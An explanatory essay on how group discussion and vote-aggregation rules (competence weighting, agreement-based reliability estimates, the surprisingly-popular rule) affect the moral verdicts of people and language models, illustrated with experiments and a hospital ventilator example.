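*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a conference in Vancouver. In one scenario, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family. Another was about an abortion after 20 weeks. Participants rated how acceptable each action was from 0 to 10, then had two minutes in groups of three to agree on a rating. In Buenos Aires, they also gave a new private rating afterwards.

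Discussion made a group's average private rating more extreme about as often (41.1 percent of debates) as it made it less extreme (42.5 percent). Groups were more likely to agree if their opinions were evenly spread, such as 0, 5 and 10, than if two members already sided against the third. The person in the middle had the most influence on the group's rating, especially if that person was confident. Navajas and colleagues conclude that groups reached agreement through mediation rather than by deferring to the majority.

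Mediation settles disputes well, but it is doubtful whether it helps people find the truth. If a late abortion is either entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable, a group whose members start at 0, 5 and 10 and settle on 5 is wrong, even though one member was right before the discussion. An article by the experimenters for TED reports that more than a third of the groups whose members began with completely opposite views reached consensus, and that small-group discussion made collective answers to factual questions much more accurate. The researchers could check the factual answers, but on the moral questions they could measure only agreement.

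Private verdicts help us tell whether people were persuaded or merely went along. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) summarizes an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. Groups gave more utilitarian verdicts than individuals: they were more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater total benefit. But the members' private judgments did not change, so they had agreed to verdicts they did not necessarily believe.

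Private judgments did change in another experiment. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025), 200 people in groups of four discussed ten dilemmas like the trolley problem. Afterwards, the variance of private ratings within a group was 42 percent lower, and ratings were on average about half as far from the group's consensus. The participants had apparently changed their minds, but either good arguments or a wish to fit in could have caused this.

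Discussion makes some groups more utilitarian and others less so. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study in a culture that emphasizes interdependence, 52.9 percent of quick verdicts were utilitarian, compared with 43.7 percent after individual reflection and 37.0 percent after group discussion. If the dilemmas in these experiments have the same right answers everywhere, discussion moved at least some groups away from the truth.

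A better test would use groups that start with different mixes of opinion and compare their final verdicts. If arguments drive the result, groups that mostly favor moving the ventilator at first and groups that mostly oppose it should reach the same verdict. If members compromise, each group should end near the middle of its members' starting opinions. Navajas and colleagues' results look more like compromise, at least after two minutes of discussion. Even if all groups reached the same verdict, a bad argument might have convinced them.

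### When models see each other's answers

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had strongly divided people. Both models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and explanation and could revise its own, for up to four rounds. Depending on the pair, the models agreed immediately on 53 to 66 percent of the dilemmas and never agreed on 9 to 17 percent.

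GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 percent of dilemmas when its partner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 0.6 percent, or six dilemmas, when its partner was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement through debate on about 290 dilemmas. They settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict in all but at most six of these, so asking GPT-4.1 alone would have given nearly the same verdicts without a debate.

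When models answered one after another, each seeing the earlier verdicts first, GPT-4.1 conformed much more than Claude did, so it was not simply better at defending its views. Verdicts in this setup depended heavily on who spoke first, which has no bearing on who was to blame.

Discussion can change the verdict even when the participants are all copies of one model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of each of six models discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. Discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80 percent on dilemmas in which someone must directly harm one person to help more people, but it made no significant difference on dilemmas about indirect harm. The copies had no separate evidence to share, although six rounds of writing may have produced arguments that a single answer would not.

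The same shift can have different causes in people and models. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* examined why human groups are more utilitarian than individuals. Keshmirian and colleagues report that it found groups care more about consequences, not less about moral rules. Some of the models became less sensitive to moral rules in groups, while others became more impartial between strangers and people they were supposed to be close to. All of these changes could produce the same verdict on the ventilator, though a hospital might welcome one and reject another.

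Questions with known answers let us check whether revising helps. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, told models how many others had chosen each answer but not why, which separates the pressure to conform from any benefit of hearing arguments. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus 71 to 100 percent of the time when most models started out right, and 0 to 32 percent of the time when most started out wrong. Increasing the number of models from 6 to 24 did not help. Correct minorities usually lost, though Hu had only 5 to 21 such cases per test.

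We might let models correct their mistakes but stop them from abandoning right answers. Hu points out that this requires knowing whether the first answer was right, which is the original problem. Signals such as a model's stated confidence or its internal activity only partly indicated whether it was. Given one right and one wrong first answer, the best signals identified the right one 64 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

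Avoiding false unanimity did help. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when all the other models gave the same wrong answer as when the others disagreed with each other. A committee could apply this by recording each member's verdict and reasons before the discussion, then sharing the reasons before the vote count. It would keep the independent verdicts for comparison, and members would hear the arguments before they knew which side was winning.

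### Giving better voters more weight

If we know how competent each voter is, we can use that instead of counting everyone equally. Suppose both answers seem equally likely beforehand and voters err independently. A yes vote from someone with competence p multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each voter's best weight is

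weight = log(p / (1 − p))

We add the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total, which is always the more probable answer. A voter with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with p = 0.6 gets 0.41, so the first counts about as much as five of the second. A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

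Suppose two experts are each right with probability 0.9 and three other voters with probability 0.6. A simple majority of the five is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than either expert alone. With the best weights, the experts decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when the experts disagree. The group is then right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

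The formula can give voters too much weight if they share errors. Suppose three voters with p = 0.7 always vote alike, and a fourth, independent voter has p = 0.8. The three have a combined weight of 2.54 against 1.39 for the fourth. They therefore always win, and the group is right 70 percent of the time. The three should count as one voter with a weight of 0.85, which would let the fourth decide and raise accuracy to 80 percent.

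Weighting adds information from a track record, such as the past forecasts Douven used to learn weights for models. The hospital has no such record for moral verdicts. It could ask people how confident they are, but in Navajas and colleagues' experiment, people with extreme moral ratings tended to be more confident than people with moderate ones. Weighting by confidence would therefore favor extreme views, whether or not they were right.

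### Estimating reliability from agreement

Statisticians can sometimes work out how reliable voters are without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose three voters answer many yes-or-no questions, err independently and are equally competent whichever answer is right. If A₁₂ is the share of questions on which voters 1 and 2 agree, and likewise for the other pairs, then

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1) × (2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

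For example, suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and 2 and 3 on 56 percent. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and voter 1's competence is 0.9 or 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.8 or 0.2 for voter 2 and 0.6 or 0.4 for voter 3. To choose the higher figures, we have to assume that most voters are better than chance, which is what people dispute on contested moral questions.

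Shared errors cause a worse problem. Suppose voters 1 and 2 are each right 60 percent of the time but share so many errors that they agree on 90 percent of questions, while voter 3 is independent and right 80 percent of the time. The formula then estimates competence at 0.95 for voters 1 and 2 and 0.57 for voter 3, so a committee that trusted these estimates would disregard its most accurate member.

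Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, use a more elaborate version of this idea to combine models' moral judgments. They had models rate the acceptability of behavior in 42,501 everyday dilemmas from 0 to 1 under each of five moral theories. Their method assumes that each set of ratings reflects a hidden verdict, acceptable or unacceptable. It estimates the verdicts, then estimates how clearly each model's ratings separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior, and uses this to revise the verdicts, repeating until the results settle. Models whose ratings separate the two more clearly get more weight.

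To test the method, the researchers added a fake model that rated every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. With a simple average, the fake model matched the consensus better than any real one, because its extreme ratings moved the average so much. The new method gave its ratings little weight. This is an advantage, but random ratings are the easiest errors to detect, because they don't track the other models' ratings. If most of the models had learned the same prejudice from the same texts, the method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

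Yuan and colleagues then adjusted the model that agreed least with the consensus, Llama 2 13B, by training its internal representations of the names of two theories. In a group of four models, its agreement with the consensus on verdicts according to deontology rose from 38 to 59 on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 2 13B was an old and fairly weak model, so it may well have misunderstood deontology. But the method would also pull a model toward the consensus when that model was right and the others were wrong, and the model's vote would be less independent after the training.

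When the researchers tried this with four Llama models, the adjusted model's agreement with the consensus fell. They take this as a sign that the method doesn't create a false consensus when models disagree too much. They say they aim for coherence, not correctness, and they leave open what would make one moral consensus better than another. For the hospital, the method would produce a careful summary of what the models have in common, which may include their mistakes.

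### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

All the rules so far tend to favor the larger side unless we know who the better voters are. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can pick a minority's answer without that knowledge. Each voter gives a verdict and predicts how others will vote. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than voters predicted on average.

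The usual example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is much more famous. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through the example with the following figures.

| Voters | Share of voters | Verdict | Predicted share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 80% | Yes | 95% |
| Informed | 20% | No | 80% |

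The average prediction is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent yes, but only 80 percent vote yes. "No" wins because it gets 20 percent of the votes, more than the 8 percent people predicted on average. The predictions add information because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

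The rule therefore works only if an informed minority foresees the majority's error and everyone reports honestly. But a minority can foresee disagreement without being right. Suppose 90 percent of people believe that astronauts landed on the Moon and predict that 98 percent will say so. The other 10 percent think the landings were faked, and correctly predict that 90 percent will disagree with them. The average prediction is then that 97 percent will say the landings were real. Only 90 percent do, so the rule gives the answer that they were faked. The proof that the rule works excludes such cases by assuming that people start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence, which they interpret correctly.

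Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the rule on language models by asking them for their own answers and for the percentage of models that would answer yes. On the hardest set, 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the rule to choose the answer less popular than predicted gave the right answer 80 percent of the time. On the other sets of questions, the reversed rule did no better than chance.

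The 80 percent figure does not mean that the reversed rule is useful, because majority votes did so badly on the same questions that reversing them would have been right about 71 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models were also better at predicting each other's answers than at finding the truth, and none had separate knowledge like that of people who have heard of Harrisburg.

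Moral reformers met part of the requirement. Abolitionists in slave-owning societies knew that most people around them disagreed, and they could explain why, since many people profited from slavery or had grown up with it. But the rule would select their view only if it was also more common than people expected, and nobody recorded those expectations. In the Swiss referendum of 1959, about a third of voters supported women's suffrage. The rule would have selected it if voters had expected 25 percent support on average, but rejected it if they had expected 40 percent.

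Advocates of bad causes can also know that they are unpopular and have an explanation for it. A survey today could ask people for their own verdict on eating meat and for their prediction of others' verdicts. If more people voted against eating meat than respondents predicted, that would show that the public underestimates how many people object. To count the result as evidence that the objectors are right, we would need some reason to think they have noticed something others have missed, and we are more likely to find that reason in their arguments than in their predictions.

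### Which differences reduce shared error

The remaining remedy is to choose voters whose errors differ, which is easily confused with making their answers more varied. In the earlier set of mostly easy questions, voters have p = 0.8 on 80 percent of questions and p = 0.3 on the rest, and the majority of a very large group is right 80 percent of the time. Now suppose each voter answers a random half of the questions by tossing a coin. Their competence moves toward one half, to 0.65 on the first kind of question and 0.4 on the second. The error correlation ρ falls from 0.19 to 0.04, which raises the limit on the effective number of voters from about 5 to 24. Yet the majority of a very large group is still right on the same 80 percent of questions, and the majority of a group of 25 is right slightly less often than before.

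Adding voters who are misled by different questions helps much more. Suppose half the voters come from a second school of thought that is equally competent, and the questions that mislead it are unrelated to those that mislead the first. Where only one school is misled, average competence is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, so the majority of a large enough group is still right. The majority is wrong only where both schools are misled, which happens on 4 percent of the questions, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 96 percent. If half of the questions that mislead one school also mislead the other, accuracy rises only to 90 percent.

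So before adding voters, we should ask which shared error they might be free of.

| Difference between voters | Error it could reduce | Error it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling temperature | Slips in individual runs | Whatever the model learned in training |
| Several wordings of the question | Effects of one particular wording | Whatever the model learned in training |
| Models from different companies | Habits from one company's post-training | Mistakes in the texts they all learned from |
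| Models trained on separate texts | Mistakes found in only one set of texts | Mistakes common to both sets |
| People with opposite interests | Bias toward one side's interests | Assumptions that both sides share |
| People from different moral traditions | Assumptions of one tradition | Intuitions that nearly all people share |

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also suggest training models on separate data or with different aims, and giving them outside evidence to check their answers against. Such evidence would help more with the facts of the ventilator case than with the moral question, where a search would mostly find arguments the models had already learned.

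Voters can be equally competent for different reasons, but those who differ most from the rest may be less competent. In Hu's experiment, groups of different models that could revise their answers were right 60 to 66 percent of the time, while their best member was right 71 to 77 percent of the time. On moral questions, we can't measure what we lose by inviting less competent voters. The hospital can still choose people with a specific reason to notice what others miss, such as former intensive-care patients, disabled people who fear that doctors will underestimate their chances, and nurses who would have to disconnect the machine.

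The hospital could also compare these groups' verdicts before combining them, because a single pooled vote of 62 to 38 would hide a split between the groups. If nearly all the doctors would move the ventilator and nearly all the former patients would not, at least one group is mostly wrong. To find out why, the hospital can ask each group for its reasons and present the best of them to the other.
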